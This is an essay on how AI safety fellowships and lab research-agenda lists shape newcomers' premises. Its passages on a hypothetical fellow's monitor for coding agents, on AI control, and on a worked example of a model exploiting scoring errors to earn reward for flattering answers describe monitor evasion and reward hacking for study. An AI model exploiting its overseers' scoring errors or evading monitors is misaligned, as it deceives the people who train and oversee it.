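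Contact with the field did not matter much for admission. The analysis also counted how many kinds of AI safety activity each applicant had done, such as courses and research programs. By the same test, the ranked applicant had the higher count only about 53% of the time.

### How experience and references count

Admission to the empirical track also favored people who had already worked on the streams' topics. The skills score worked like this:

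score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance was 1.0 if the applicant's experience bore directly on the streams they had applied to, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and 0.60 if it was distant. The technical skills score was 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. According to *Are the composite weights right?*, MATS set the main weights by judgment rather than deriving them from data.

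Take an applicant who scores 3 out of 4 on everything except mathematics, where she gets 2. Her technical score is 0.50 × 3 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 2 = 2.8. What happens next depends on where she did her earlier research:

- With directly relevant experience, her total is 1.50 + 0.98 + 0.45 = 2.93.
- With adjacent experience, the first term falls to 1.275 and the total to about 2.71.
- With distant experience, the first term falls to 0.90 and the total to 2.33.

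These gaps are large compared with the differences among top applicants. The Anthropic stream, which the analysis describes as joint with OpenAI, gave a five-hour engineering test to applicants it was interested in. According to *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the six people who then got offers had an average skills score of 2.87, and the 80 rejected after the test averaged 2.72. The same researcher, our applicant, would score above 2.87 with direct experience and well below 2.72 with distant experience.

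The discount has a sensible basis, since a fellow with only ten or twelve weeks will get further on a familiar kind of problem. But it also passes the mentors' mix of topics on to the fellows. If most empirical streams study present models, people who have already studied them get full credit, and those people probably lean toward premise 2. The analysis found that the three multipliers were close to the best available for predicting whom streams would rank. They therefore match the mentors' preferences well, but they may not identify the people who will do the best research.

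Theorists could still get in. Of the 687 people who applied to the theory track, 36 got offers (5.2%), compared with 107 of the 1,683 who applied to the empirical track (6.4%). People could apply to several tracks, so some of those 36 may have joined an empirical stream.

Applicants also sort themselves by choosing which streams to apply to. *Stream–applicant matching* covers the 108 people who accepted an offer, of whom 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three. Someone who already accepts premise 2 will tend to apply to streams that rely on it, and someone who doubts it may prefer agent foundations. Fellows in different streams could therefore disagree on their first day, without any influence from their mentors.

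Many mentors now care more about whether someone can carry out a research project than about how much they know about AI safety strategy. The Anthropic stream's engineering test fits this pattern, since it would be hard to tell from someone's code what they think of the five lab premises. Selecting for skill admits people with a wider range of opinions, but it also admits people who have never thought about the premises and are therefore the most likely to adopt them without examining them once they start work.

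References were a stronger signal than courses. Streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organization, and 7.2% of everyone else. The second group includes 412 people with no categorized referee, many of whom had dropped out before finishing their applications. Without them, its figure rises to about 8.9%, so applicants with an AI safety referee were still roughly twice as likely to be ranked. Applicants with a referee from academic machine learning had a smaller advantage.

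A good reference may help because it shows that the applicant is a capable researcher, or because the mentor knows and trusts the person who wrote it. Either way, the applicant has usually already worked with someone in the field. MATS advises prospective applicants to try SPAR, ARENA and similar programs first. Suppose a student joins a SPAR project with no opinion about premise 2, comes to accept it, and gets a reference that helps her into MATS. Her change of mind would be a training effect of SPAR, but in a study of MATS it would count as a selection effect.

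## How mentors pass on projects and judgment

Once a fellow joins a stream, her mentors decide much of what she works on and tell her whether she is doing it well. They rarely have to argue for a lab's assumptions, because these are usually built into ordinary decisions, such as which experiment to run next.

### One fellow in the Anthropic stream

MATS's page for the Anthropic stream, *Anthropic*, lists 11 mentors, all Anthropic employees. They share one application, often supervise projects together and use common infrastructure. Suppose a fellow named Nadia joins this stream. She knows machine learning but has no settled view on any of the five lab premises.

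Her first event is the pitch session. The stream focuses on the risks of large language models, so nearly every project she hears about concerns them. Ten of the 11 mentors list "misalignment science" among their areas, and nine list AI control and monitoring. The topics include scalable oversight and "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it. Nadia compares these projects only with one another, since nobody pitches, for example, a theorem about goal-directed systems. If she chooses among ways to study language models, she may come to assume that the dangerous systems will resemble language models, and so accept premises 1 and 2. A project on scalable oversight could lead her to accept premise 4 as well. Fellows may also pitch their own projects, but Nadia is new and doesn't have one.

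She then has about a week to try projects out, which is long enough to learn whether the code runs and an effect shows up, but not whether the question matters for the risk. Projects with quick feedback will therefore look better than projects whose value depends on a long argument. A commenter on *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* similarly feared that easily measured work was crowding out more speculative and neglected agendas across MATS. A third of the summer 2023 cohort's final projects were evaluations or demonstrations, and a fifth were mechanistic interpretability. The Anthropic stream openly prefers people who can run many experiments quickly.

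In the second week, the stream assigns Nadia a project on monitoring coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. Her main mentor, who judges her progress, pitched the project and so already thinks the question is a good one.

Nadia now needs a baseline to compare her monitor with. Suppose the stream's shared code contains a set of tasks, a current model that plays the attacker, and a simple monitor that catches 60% of the attacks. Her monitor catches 80%. The 20-point gain is real, but it was measured against attackers only as capable as today's models. Someone who doubts premise 2 would want a harder test, perhaps with an attacker that has information about how the monitor works and waits until it is likely to succeed. Nadia could build that test, but it might take her a month, while the shared code lets her run the easier comparison in an afternoon.

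Her computing budget could lead her to accept premise 3. If all her results come from large experiments, she may conclude that good safety research needs a lab's resources. Anthropic's fellowship is some evidence against the strong form of that premise, since its fellows produce papers while working mainly with open-source models and public interfaces.

At weekly meetings, a mentor tells a fellow to drop one analysis, add a control to another and build the paper around a third. Like Kuhn's exemplars, these corrections teach her what a good result looks like without anyone stating a rule, and usually a good result is one that fits in a paper. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, which reproduces Anthropic's description of its fellowship, mentions an empirical project "aligned with our research priorities", with a public output as the goal. Anthropic reports that over 65%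 of its more than 200 fellows have published work from the program.

Other mentors have tried to resist this pressure. One MATS mentor observed that fellows' careers gain most from work that outsiders can easily assess, even when mentors want them to think carefully. This mentor had spent most of a 2017 internship just thinking about AI safety, and for a recent cohort looked for people who would be happy to do the same. An applicant with no technical background replied that such mentors had been very hard to find, because most seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis.

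Nadia may pick up premise 5 as she thinks about what to do next. The stream's page describes Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI as "long-term homes for safety research", which assumes that a safety researcher should be willing to work at a lab.

The same stream could teach Nadia to doubt the premises. Samuel Marks, one of the mentors, leads a team that wants to judge AI systems by whether their internal reasoning is suspicious rather than whether they behave well. His team and AI control researchers both take seriously the objection that good behavior in a present-day test may prove little. If Nadia asks why her project exists, her mentor may give her the best case against premise 2 that she has heard, but she could also finish the project without asking.

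### What mentors rate

Mentors rate MATS fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and mission alignment. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, part of the unsigned 2026 analysis, examines these ratings for four cohorts of 76 to 106 fellows each. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the ratings that accounts for the most variation between fellows. That combination would account for about 25% of the variation if the four ratings were uncorrelated, and all of it if they were perfectly correlated.

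The actual figures were 62%, 60%, 66% and 69%, with all four ratings counting about equally. If every pair of ratings had the same correlation *r*, the share would be (1 + 3*r*)/4, so these figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.47 to 0.59. Fellows rated highly for running experiments therefore tend to be rated highly for mission alignment too. Mentors still make some distinctions, since a second pattern accounts for another 21% to 23% of the differences.

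Mentors' four ratings of a fellow tend to rise and fall together. MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow influences each rating. But fellows who care about the mission may also work harder and learn more. Some mentors may also rate more generously than others, which alone would produce the pattern because fellows have different mentors. To tell these explanations apart, MATS would need several mentors to rate the same fellows independently.

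A halo effect, if there is one, could help a strong engineer whose mentor assumes that she shares the mission. It could also hurt a fellow who openly doubts her project's premise, if her mentor starts to see her as a weaker researcher. Fellows who expected this would have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. The ratings can't show whether any of this happens. Like an answer to the risk question on the application form, a high mark for mission alignment doesn't show that a fellow accepts the lab premises.

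Applications only partly predict how mentors will rate fellows. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how well test scores, education and reviewers' marks predicted fellows' average mentor rating. They explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three cohorts, each with fewer than 70 fellows. Much of the rest may come from the project and how well fellow and mentor get on, although some of it will be noise.

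The mentor's rating was also the main criterion for who could continue into the extension in the summer 2024 cohort, according to MATS's *Research Plan* (2024). For the previous cohort, MATS reported that mentors judged 77% of 56 fellows able to write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% able to get a job offer from a lab's safety team and 16% able to found a new research organization. The ability to get a lab offer was thus one of the standard measures of a fellow's quality.

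### Two disputed papers

A mentor's choices also teach a fellow what to call safety work. People argued about this on an internet forum in August 2025, after an Anthropic researcher encouraged readers to apply to the Anthropic Fellows Program. A critic replied that two papers from the program's latest round were not mainly about safety, and advised applicants to make sure they would not end up on such a project.

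Models that write out their reasoning before they answer usually do better when they reason for longer. One of the papers, *Inverse Scaling in Test-time Compute* by Gema, Hägele and colleagues, looked for tasks where longer reasoning makes the answers worse. Six of its 14 authors were Anthropic fellows, and two others, Ethan Perez and Joe Benton, were mentors in the Anthropic stream. The tasks included counting problems with irrelevant details, predictions from misleading data, logic puzzles and tests of dangerous behavior. Claude models became more distracted by the irrelevant details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's models resisted the distractions but relied too heavily on how a problem was framed.

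The critic granted that the paper included a safety result, because longer reasoning had worsened performance on a test of self-preservation. But most of the paper was about ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's claim about safety was modest. It said that most models were stable on the safety tasks however long they reasoned, but that the exceptions meant safety evaluations should cover long reasoning as well as short.

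The critic was harsher about the other paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Perez and Marks. Developers often train a model on labels, meaning people's judgments of which answers are right or better. The paper's method instead draws the training signal from the model itself, favoring sets of answers in which each can be predicted from the others. It did about as well as training on human labels in tests of common misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness. The researchers also used it to train a chat assistant that outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision.

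The critic thought that this was mostly a way to make models more capable, and had three objections to calling it safety work:

- The test of common misconceptions has "truthful" in its name, but it measures whether a model knows the right answer. A dishonest model could also know it.
- The test that was supposed to cover helpfulness and harmlessness consists almost entirely of innocent requests, such as designing a sudoku puzzle, so it can't show much about harmlessness.
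- Scalable oversight is supposed to pass the right values on to a more powerful system. A set of answers can be perfectly consistent and express bad values. If the method counted as oversight anyway, then so would almost any technique by which AI helps to train better AI.

Premise 4 partly determines how convincing the last objection is. If AI systems are going to do research that people can't check, someone has to find a way to train them without human labels, and Wen and colleagues' method is natural to try. A person who expects humans to do most of the research has less reason to want the method, and will mainly notice that it improves models.

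Later work gives some support to both sides. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods of this kind on three realistic difficulties that could make them unsafe, and no method did reliably well. This result fits the critic's doubts that the technique could be trusted with stronger systems. But three of the five authors were MATS fellows and the other two worked at Anthropic, so people in the same programs were looking for the weaknesses and publishing them.

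In the forum thread, one defender of the program largely accepted the critic's description but disagreed that it was a problem. By his count, about one project in six had turned out not to be mainly about safety, and another one in six was useful for both safety and capabilities. He thought this was a good ratio because research depends on a few big successes, projects often change direction, and fellows who have spent months on a subject should be able to publish what they found. He also estimated that the world invests about 30 times as much in capabilities as in safety, so he thought an occasional contribution to capabilities would make little difference.

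The critic answered that applicants should at least know the ratio in advance, since they might otherwise have to decide halfway through whether to refuse a project. That seems fair, and it doesn't conflict with the defense, because a program can take risks on projects and still tell people how often those projects turn into something else.

Much of the thread then concerned "safetywashing", a term modeled on greenwashing that means presenting work as safety research when it isn't. One commenter objected that this was an attack on people's motives. The commenter knew several of the papers' authors, was confident that they sincerely cared about safety, and guessed that both papers did more good than harm. Someone had compared them to tobacco company scientists, but those scientists had not spent years worrying about cigarettes before taking the job.

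The commenter then added that this defense was about the supervisors, and that junior people who wanted a job might not stand up to a more experienced mentor even if they disagreed. The commenter made this point in passing and gave no evidence about any actual fellow, but it is plausible for someone whose extension depends on the mentor's rating. A fellow who keeps quiet for this reason hasn't adopted the premise, even if she works as though it were true.

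Another participant replied that sincere people can still make mistakes that tend to favor their employer's money or reputation, because people are good at rationalizing. On this view, most safetywashing is unconscious, and years in the safety community offer little protection against it. In *evhub's Shortform*, where Evan Hubinger asked what Anthropic should do differently, a commenter similarly wrote that people's working environment influences them in ways that are hard to notice or avoid, even when they are trying to do what matters for safety.

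The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, since the person defending the authors had also said that people can absorb subtle biases from those around them. They disagreed about whether this had happened here and whether "safetywashing" was a fair name for it. Two papers are too few to settle that, so a better test would be to collect many borderline projects from labs and independent groups, hide where each came from, and ask outsiders which ones are safety research. If the labs' labels were biased, the labs would call more of their borderline projects safety research than the outsiders did, and this gap would be larger than the one for the independent groups.

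### Deferring to mentors or to other newcomers

Program organizers were discussing deference well before that dispute. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) responded for MATS to several criticisms of fast growth in the field. One was that fellows might defer to their mentors and not examine important assumptions, which would weaken reasoning across the field.

Ryan Kidd accepted that this was a real concern. He said MATS encouraged fellows to take ownership of their projects and told them to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn a mentor's way of thinking well enough to use it without taking it as settled. MATS invited seminar speakers with opposing views, and several fellows had switched mentors when their interests diverged. Fellows usually shared an office with their own stream, so MATS tried to mix the streams in housing and discussion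 groups. Kidd also thought it helped that fellows spent far more time with each other than with their mentors.

One reader objected that the criticism Kidd was answering had called some newcomers too naive and others too deferential, and that fixing one problem can make the other worse. In the reader's view, newcomers who don't learn from experienced people pick up their skills and research taste from other newcomers instead of thinking independently. The reader argued that if the field is making progress at all, beginners should expect to defer to the people who made it, at least at first, and that the field needs more mentors who are willing to teach.

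MATS agreed that it needed to avoid both a field full of overconfident beginners who repeat basic mistakes because they haven't learned from experts, and a field stuck in its existing approaches because everyone learns from experts and then defers to them. MATS therefore tries to select people who can absorb a mentor's thinking and then gives them opportunities to question it with their peers.

Peers are probably better at questioning than at teaching. A fellow from a theory stream could easily ask Nadia why the attacker in her experiment is no smarter than today's models. He may not know how to build a smarter one, though her mentor might. This only works if fellows from different streams discuss questions like this, and sharing a house doesn't guarantee that they will.

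There is little evidence on how mentoring affects fellows' judgment. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked fellows how much they had improved on a ten-point scale. They reported average gains of 1.93 points for breadth of knowledge, 1.35 for research taste and 1.25 for constructing a theory of change. But a fellow could have reported a gain in research taste when her taste had only moved closer to her mentor's.

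### Research plans and strategy workshops

The most direct remedy MATS has tried is having fellows write down their assumptions. The research plan for summer 2024 was two to five pages long, and MATS expected it to take five to eight hours. In it, fellows had to describe the project's threat model and theory of change, which the later mid-program report also covered, and explain why they had chosen the project.

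Graders could award up to 20 points for the threat model, 40 for the theory of change and 40 for planned activities and outputs. In the theory of change, they looked for key assumptions, uncertainties and ways the project could fail. Nadia could earn credit by writing that her result matters only if later models attack in roughly the same way as current ones. This would turn an unexamined default into an assumption she could discuss with her mentor.

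Other features of the assignment could work against this. Fellows wrote the plan after starting a project, so they were explaining a choice they or their mentors had already made. MATS modeled the plan on a grant application and wanted fellows to learn to explain their work in a way that appeals to funders, which is a different skill from finding the work's weakest point. The rubric did not include a comparison with a rival approach. MATS also told fellows to assume that their mentor would read the plan and consider it in the evaluation, so a fellow who thought her mentor's agenda was mistaken had a reason to be tactful.

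Mentors' ratings of fellows are only weakly related to the scores the fellows' plans receive. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares the two in three cohorts using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both scores put fellows in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations were 0.23 (72 fellows), 0.11 (98 fellows) and 0.06 (86 fellows). In groups this size, chance alone could easily produce correlations of up to about 0.2 in either direction, so the apparent decline is weak evidence of a real change. Plan scores predicted who would publish no better than they predicted mentors' ratings.

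One explanation is that the grading is mostly noise. The analysis also suggests another, that graders and mentors value different things. The graders reward a clear account of how a project would reduce risk, while mentors may care more about whether the fellow can carry it out. If so, a mentor can rate a fellow very highly despite a weak account of why the work matters. The analysis still recommends keeping the plans because they make fellows think that question through.

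MATS has also tried to teach strategy, meaning how AI might develop and which research would help. In winter 2023–24 it replaced a course called Alignment 201 with AI strategy discussions. It has since run many strategy workshops and reading groups, but fellows have shown much less interest in them than in the seminars. MATS says the average fellow now probably spends far more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than three years earlier. It thinks this is good, and says many technical mentors believe people can learn strategy and research taste on the job.

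A commenter suggested that fellows stay away from the workshops because they are competing for extension funding. MATS replied that it had accepted 75% of the last cohort into the extension, so the pressure might not be very strong. Fellows may still feel pressure when their chances are good, so the figure doesn't rule out this explanation. They might also prefer experiments, which is plausible given how MATS selects them. Whatever the reason, if people learn strategy on the job, they learn it from their supervisors, and a fellow in a lab's stream is supervised by someone who works at the lab.

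### Refine

A program could instead ask newcomers to develop their own research agendas. Adam Shimi tried this in 2022 with Refine, a three-month paid program at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, he argued that people wrongly think they must master mathematics or machine learning before they can contribute new ideas. He added that newcomers who start alone get almost no feedback, because the main way to get it is to ask other researchers, and they don't know any.

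Refine had no mentors in the MATS sense. Shimi wanted people with unusual ways of thinking who would develop agendas radically different from the existing ones. Shimi (2022), in *What I Learned Running Refine*, reported how the five participants had turned out:

- Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches.
- One was still developing an idea.
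- One had found a neglected way to help the field grow.
- One felt a need for more training before working on alignment directly.

Shimi scored this as zero out of five by his own standard. He still thought the program had been of some use. The participants published about 25 posts on a research forum, and every participant said that Refine had helped them more than what they would otherwise have done. Someone who knew the program thought his standard was too harsh, because even a well-run program will rarely produce a new direction and three months is too short to expect one.

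Shimi blamed his recruiting first. He had advertised on the usual websites and chat groups for people interested in AI safety, which attracted people who were alike in many ways and, he wrote, left no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. Most participants did well on the traits he thought independent work requires, such as generating their own ideas and tolerating the emotional and material difficulties, but each still needed to improve on at least one. He also faulted the program for spending much of its time on his own concepts instead of starting with a survey of the field and exercises in finding holes in existing theories.

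These results make it harder to blame lab mentors for all of the conformity among new researchers. Refine's participants had no lab mentor or assigned project and were told to be original, yet the two who settled on a research idea stayed fairly close to established work. They may have absorbed the field's assumptions from what they read before they applied, or the established approaches may simply look promising to most people who study the problem. Refine had only five participants and no comparison group, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

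Shimi ended the program after one cohort. He had come to doubt that producing new researchers was the right goal, since it left the hard question of how to solve alignment to the next generation, and he preferred to work on it himself. He also thought that MATS was training people well for conceptual work. Others have since returned to the idea in a different form. *AFFINE*, a retrospective on a short residential seminar, describes participants teaching one another and looking for their own ways to frame the alignment problem, with mentors available to discuss method.

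## Lists of open problems published by labs

Refine's participants had to find their own research questions, but most newcomers start with someone else's, from a mentor's pitch or a problem list. A list reaches many more people than a mentor, including people who never get into a fellowship, but its readers usually can't ask why a question was included.

### How a question can carry an assumption

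Suppose two roommates have invited friends to dinner, and one asks, "Should we cook the salmon, the lamb or the chicken?" Her question can influence what happens even though she hasn't claimed anything. Naming three dishes suggests all three are worth considering. Leaving out vegetarian food makes people less likely to think of it, though she may have nothing against it. She also assumes they will cook instead of going to a restaurant.

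Her assumption is a presupposition, something that must be true for a question to have a straightforward answer. Her roommate accepts it by saying "the lamb". If he would rather go out, he has to challenge the question, which takes more effort and may seem rude.

Problem lists can influence newcomers in the same ways. If a list contains 20 experiments on language models, a reader will probably conclude that such experiments are worth doing. If it contains no mathematics of goal-directed systems, she may never learn that anyone works on it. And if one of the problems is how to monitor an AI system that is trying to deceive its developers, she has to assume that somebody will run such a system before she can answer.

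A researcher working on a listed problem can use an "if" to make her conclusions conditional on the assumption behind it, as fellows can in their mid-program reports. But the lists rarely include a reminder to do this, and the "if" is easy to forget after a summer's work.

### What Anthropic recommended in 2025

On 10 January 2025, Anthropic's Alignment Science team published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which lists no individual authors. Members of the team described problems they thought were important, and the team sorted these into categories. The team gave no other criterion for inclusion and did not rank the problems.

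Nearly every entry begins with a question, and the main headings cover these topics:

- **Evaluating capabilities:** how to measure what AI systems can do in practice, since models soon reach top scores on many tests.
- **Evaluating alignment:** whether a model has goals of its own, what it is "thinking", how its persona affects its behavior, and whether the reasoning it writes out is its real reasoning.
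- **AI control:** how to catch a misbehaving model by watching its inputs and outputs, its internal activity, or anything unusual.
- **Scalable oversight:** how to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors.
- **Adversarial robustness:** how to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer forbids.
- **Miscellaneous:** how to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and how to prevent harm from many AI agents interacting.

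The team compared the list to a "tasting menu" and said it was not comprehensive. Many entries were work the team wanted to see done but lacked the capacity to do. It also said it was not necessarily working on these projects or going to support them.

The introduction describes researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risk but struggle to find technical work they can do today that AI developers will find useful for making future systems safe. This presupposes that developers will keep building more advanced systems (the forecast in premise 5) and that research done now can help make them safe, which is close to premise 2. It also makes developers the main users of the research. A result that would mostly help a government decide whether to ban a system doesn't fit this description very well, although the team does want the entry on capabilities to help society as a whole.

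On premise 1, the team wrote that the futures in which its research matters, those with substantial catastrophic risk from AI, "will have been radically transformed by AI development". The team was describing the futures it plans for, since its work would make little difference in the others, rather than forecasting that such a transformation will happen. It also acknowledged that experts disagree widely about where AI is heading. A fellow could work on any entry as a bet while thinking that such a transformation is unlikely.

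The list treats premise 2 unevenly. In one entry, Anthropic suggests training simple detectors on a model's internal activity, but warns that a detector trained on artificial examples of bad behavior might miss real cases and says researchers would have to check. In other entries, it proposes experiments on present models without raising the same doubt.

The list has no entry for agent foundations, and the team explicitly invites theory only in the entry on interacting agents, where it suggests game theory. But omissions are poor evidence of what a lab values. The list includes little on mechanistic interpretability because the team refers readers to the Anthropic interpretability team's blog. The list also has no separate entry for model organisms or the welfare of AI systems, yet both are research areas in Anthropic's fellowship.

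The list has become part of how people prepare for that fellowship. Anthropic's job page for the May and July 2026 cohorts refers applicants to it, and to the original fellowship announcement, for representative projects, and Anthropic still recommends it to people applying for January 2027. The team first offered these suggestions to outsiders without promising any support, but they now serve as examples of what applicants might do with Anthropic's money and mentors. Selection includes a research discussion, which gives applicants a good reason to study the list as if it were complete, although it is only a sample.

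### The premises behind one entry

In the entry on scalable oversight, Anthropic asks whether people can design oversight that will "continue to work for smarter-than-human AI systems". Developers train a model partly by scoring its outputs. Nobody can observe an output's true quality directly, and the score differs from it whenever the people doing the scoring make mistakes.

Suppose a model can give an honest answer or a flattering one:

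| Answer | True quality (*R\**) | Score from people (*R*) | Error (*R* − *R\**) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Flattering | 3 | 9 | +6 |

Training on *R* rewards the flattering answer, which scores 9, over the honest answer, which scores 7, although the honest answer is much better. A model that can predict the errors in *R* can exploit them on purpose.

Anthropic proposes studying this with a task for which researchers do know the true standard, *R\**. They introduce systematic errors to create a faulty version, *R*, and make sure the model understands the errors, for example by describing some of them in its instructions. They then train the model on *R*, perhaps with an oversight technique that they hope will help, and grade it by *R\**. If the technique works, the model should do well by *R\** despite being trained on faulty scores.

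A newcomer who takes on this project relies on at least seven premises. Some come from the wording of the question, others from the method or the decision to spend time on the project.

| Premise | Where it comes in | Support in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Systems smarter than people will exist, or are likely enough to prepare for | Wording | None |
| Oversight works now, since otherwise it couldn't "continue" to work | Wording | Stated for cases where people can reliably tell good outputs from bad |
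| Developers will still train those systems by scoring what they do | Method | None |
| Scoring will get harder as systems improve | Choice of project | Argued: experts disagree on hard problems, overseers make systematic mistakes, and good judgments become expensive |
| A capable model might learn to exploit the mistakes | Method | Argued, with a comparison to a student who gives a less intelligent teacher the answers that get high grades |
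| Errors that researchers introduce today resemble the ones that will matter later | Method | None |
| Overseeing such systems is worth working on, even for someone who would prefer that nobody built them | Choice of project | None |

The team argues for two of the seven, states one and leaves four without support. The two it argues for explain why oversight is difficult. The four without support include those most likely to divide people who would do this research from people who wouldn't, and they overlap with premises 1, 2 and 5.

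Leaving out these arguments is normal for a list of research directions, which would be unreadable if every entry included a debate about the future of AI. The arguments may also exist elsewhere. In 2024, Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety group at Anthropic, published his personal view of what a company like Anthropic would have to accomplish for broadly superhuman AI to go well. Newcomers can test some of the premises if they read that essay, but they will probably accept them without examining them if they go straight from the list to the experiment.

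A premise can become outdated even when a list supports it. In its 2025 list, Anthropic cites earlier research and warns that a model's written reasoning, known as chain of thought, may systematically misrepresent why the model did something. Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for Google DeepMind's safety team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say the team's work seems to have moved the field away from the belief that chain of thought is often unfaithful. This is the team's impression of its influence, and it doesn't prove Anthropic wrong. But an applicant who relied only on the 2025 list would not know that researchers at another lab had challenged one of its premises.

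### Earlier lists

Frontier labs have helped to write problem lists for a decade. Dario Amodei and five colleagues, most of them at Google Brain or OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) to highlight five problems that were "ready for experimentation today": avoiding harmful side effects, avoiding reward hacking (when a system gets a high score without doing what its designer wanted), scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions change. Their running example was a household cleaning robot, which would cause a harmful side effect if it knocked over a vase while mopping.

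*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave machine learning researchers problems to work on when much of the discussion was about distant superintelligence. It also treated harm as an accident, in which a designer had one thing in mind and the system did another, and it classified problems by where in the technical design process they arose. That leaves out harm from a system that does exactly what its designer wanted when the designer shouldn't have wanted it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases to find what this kind of framework misses. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the original paper with a 2022 list by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which also covered monitoring and the safety of the wider setting, including cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

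Researchers still used the 2016 list years later. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark and organizes its discussion of AI safety around the five problems, although it notes that other researchers had prioritized topics such as containment and how to specify values. Anthropic, where Amodei is now chief executive, names the 2016 paper among the earlier work that its research continues. Scalable oversight was still a main heading in 2025, but its meaning had changed. In 2016 researchers worried mostly that good feedback would be too expensive to give often. By 2025 they also worried that the people giving feedback might not understand what they were judging.

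Lists on narrower subjects can become outdated much faster. In late 2022, Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* offered beginners questions on toy language models, simple algorithms inside networks, and other topics. In July 2024 he added a note warning readers that he no longer recommended the list as a reliable source of problems, partly because it didn't mention sparse autoencoders, which he considered one of the more interesting areas. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Less than a year later, a funder was asking interpretability researchers to look beyond them because they had become the most widely studied approach. Beginners who followed either the list or the note a year late would have missed the change.

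In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million through its Superalignment Fast Grants for outside research on aligning systems smarter than people. Its list of suggested topics included scalable oversight, interpretability and weak-to-strong generalization, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's judgments and see whether it can outperform the weaker model. OpenAI's own researchers had tried this by using GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4.

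OpenAI has since dissolved the superalignment team, according to a New Yorker investigation described in The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. The team's question still appears on Anthropic's 2025 list, in an entry on weak-to-strong generalization that uses the GPT-2 experiment as its example. Two former members of the team, Jan Leike and Collin Burns, are among the possible mentors for Anthropic's fellows. Research questions can thus move between labs with the people who work on them.

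### Lists from outside the labs

If labs' interests alone explained what is on their lists, lists from other organizations should look very different. Three of them appeared in 2025:

- The UK AI Security Institute published *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* for a new grant fund, and said it had deliberately chosen areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated.
- Coefficient Giving published Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* under its former name. It expected to spend about $40 million across 21 research areas.
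- Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, combined the views of about 30 researchers from 18 organizations. Apollo Research, a nonprofit, put them together on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a funder.

| List | Authors employed by labs | Topics shared with Anthropic's list | Topics missing from Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No individual authors named | AI control, interpretability, evaluation, scalable oversight | Cryptography, computational complexity, learning theory, cognitive science |
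| Open Philanthropy | No individual authors named | AI control, jailbreaks, unlearning, monitoring internal activity, written reasoning | Backdoors, new model architectures, theory of what training teaches a model, critiques of research agendas |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Five (three at Anthropic, one of whom did the work before joining, and two at Google DeepMind) | Understanding a model's internal reasoning | Socio-technical problems of interpretability |

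The biggest difference is the amount of theory. The UK agenda has 11 areas, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and the first five are branches of mathematics, computer science and economics. This is evidence that Anthropic's list reflects a particular taste in research and not simply what is worth doing. It is weaker evidence that working at a lab creates that taste, because Open Philanthropy, a funder, shares much of it. Its guide to the 21 areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), says that experiments, where they are possible, are a more sensible way to answer questions about current language models than theorizing.

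Open Philanthropy starred eight areas it particularly wanted to fund, seven of them outside its small theory cluster. It discouraged applications in three areas: more transparent architectures, conceptual work on AI risk, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It thought architectures and conceptual work had attracted more interest than their tractability warranted, and it admitted that it might lack the expertise to recognize a good proposal in any of the three. It also said its whole list favored subjects its evaluators knew.

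The outside lists depart from the labs' topics more than from their premises. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions that they may attempt, and to design systems that don't attempt them. Both goals assume that the systems will be built. Open Philanthropy also planned for a future in which someone deploys very capable AI.

But Open Philanthropy did more to help newcomers see its assumptions. It devoted a whole part of its call to its motivations and recommended that people new to the field read that part first. That part described two scenarios that particularly concerned Open Philanthropy and acknowledged that the kind of misalignment it feared was speculative. At the start of the call, it admitted that no one knew how long the recent steady progress would last. It also treated premise 4 partly as an open question, suggesting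 a project on when people could safely hand alignment research over to AI systems and whether they could check the results. Unfortunately, that project belongs to the conceptual work that Open Philanthropy discouraged most applicants from choosing.

UK AISI's alignment team uses a method that could make premises visible in another way. It starts by sketching safety cases instead of collecting questions from staff. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The team looks for gaps in each argument and turns them into problems for specialists. A mathematician who gets one of these problems can look up which step it is meant to repair and what the other steps assume. The resulting list can still be unbalanced. UK AISI says many of its alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate because its teams and collaborators had worked on those subjects.

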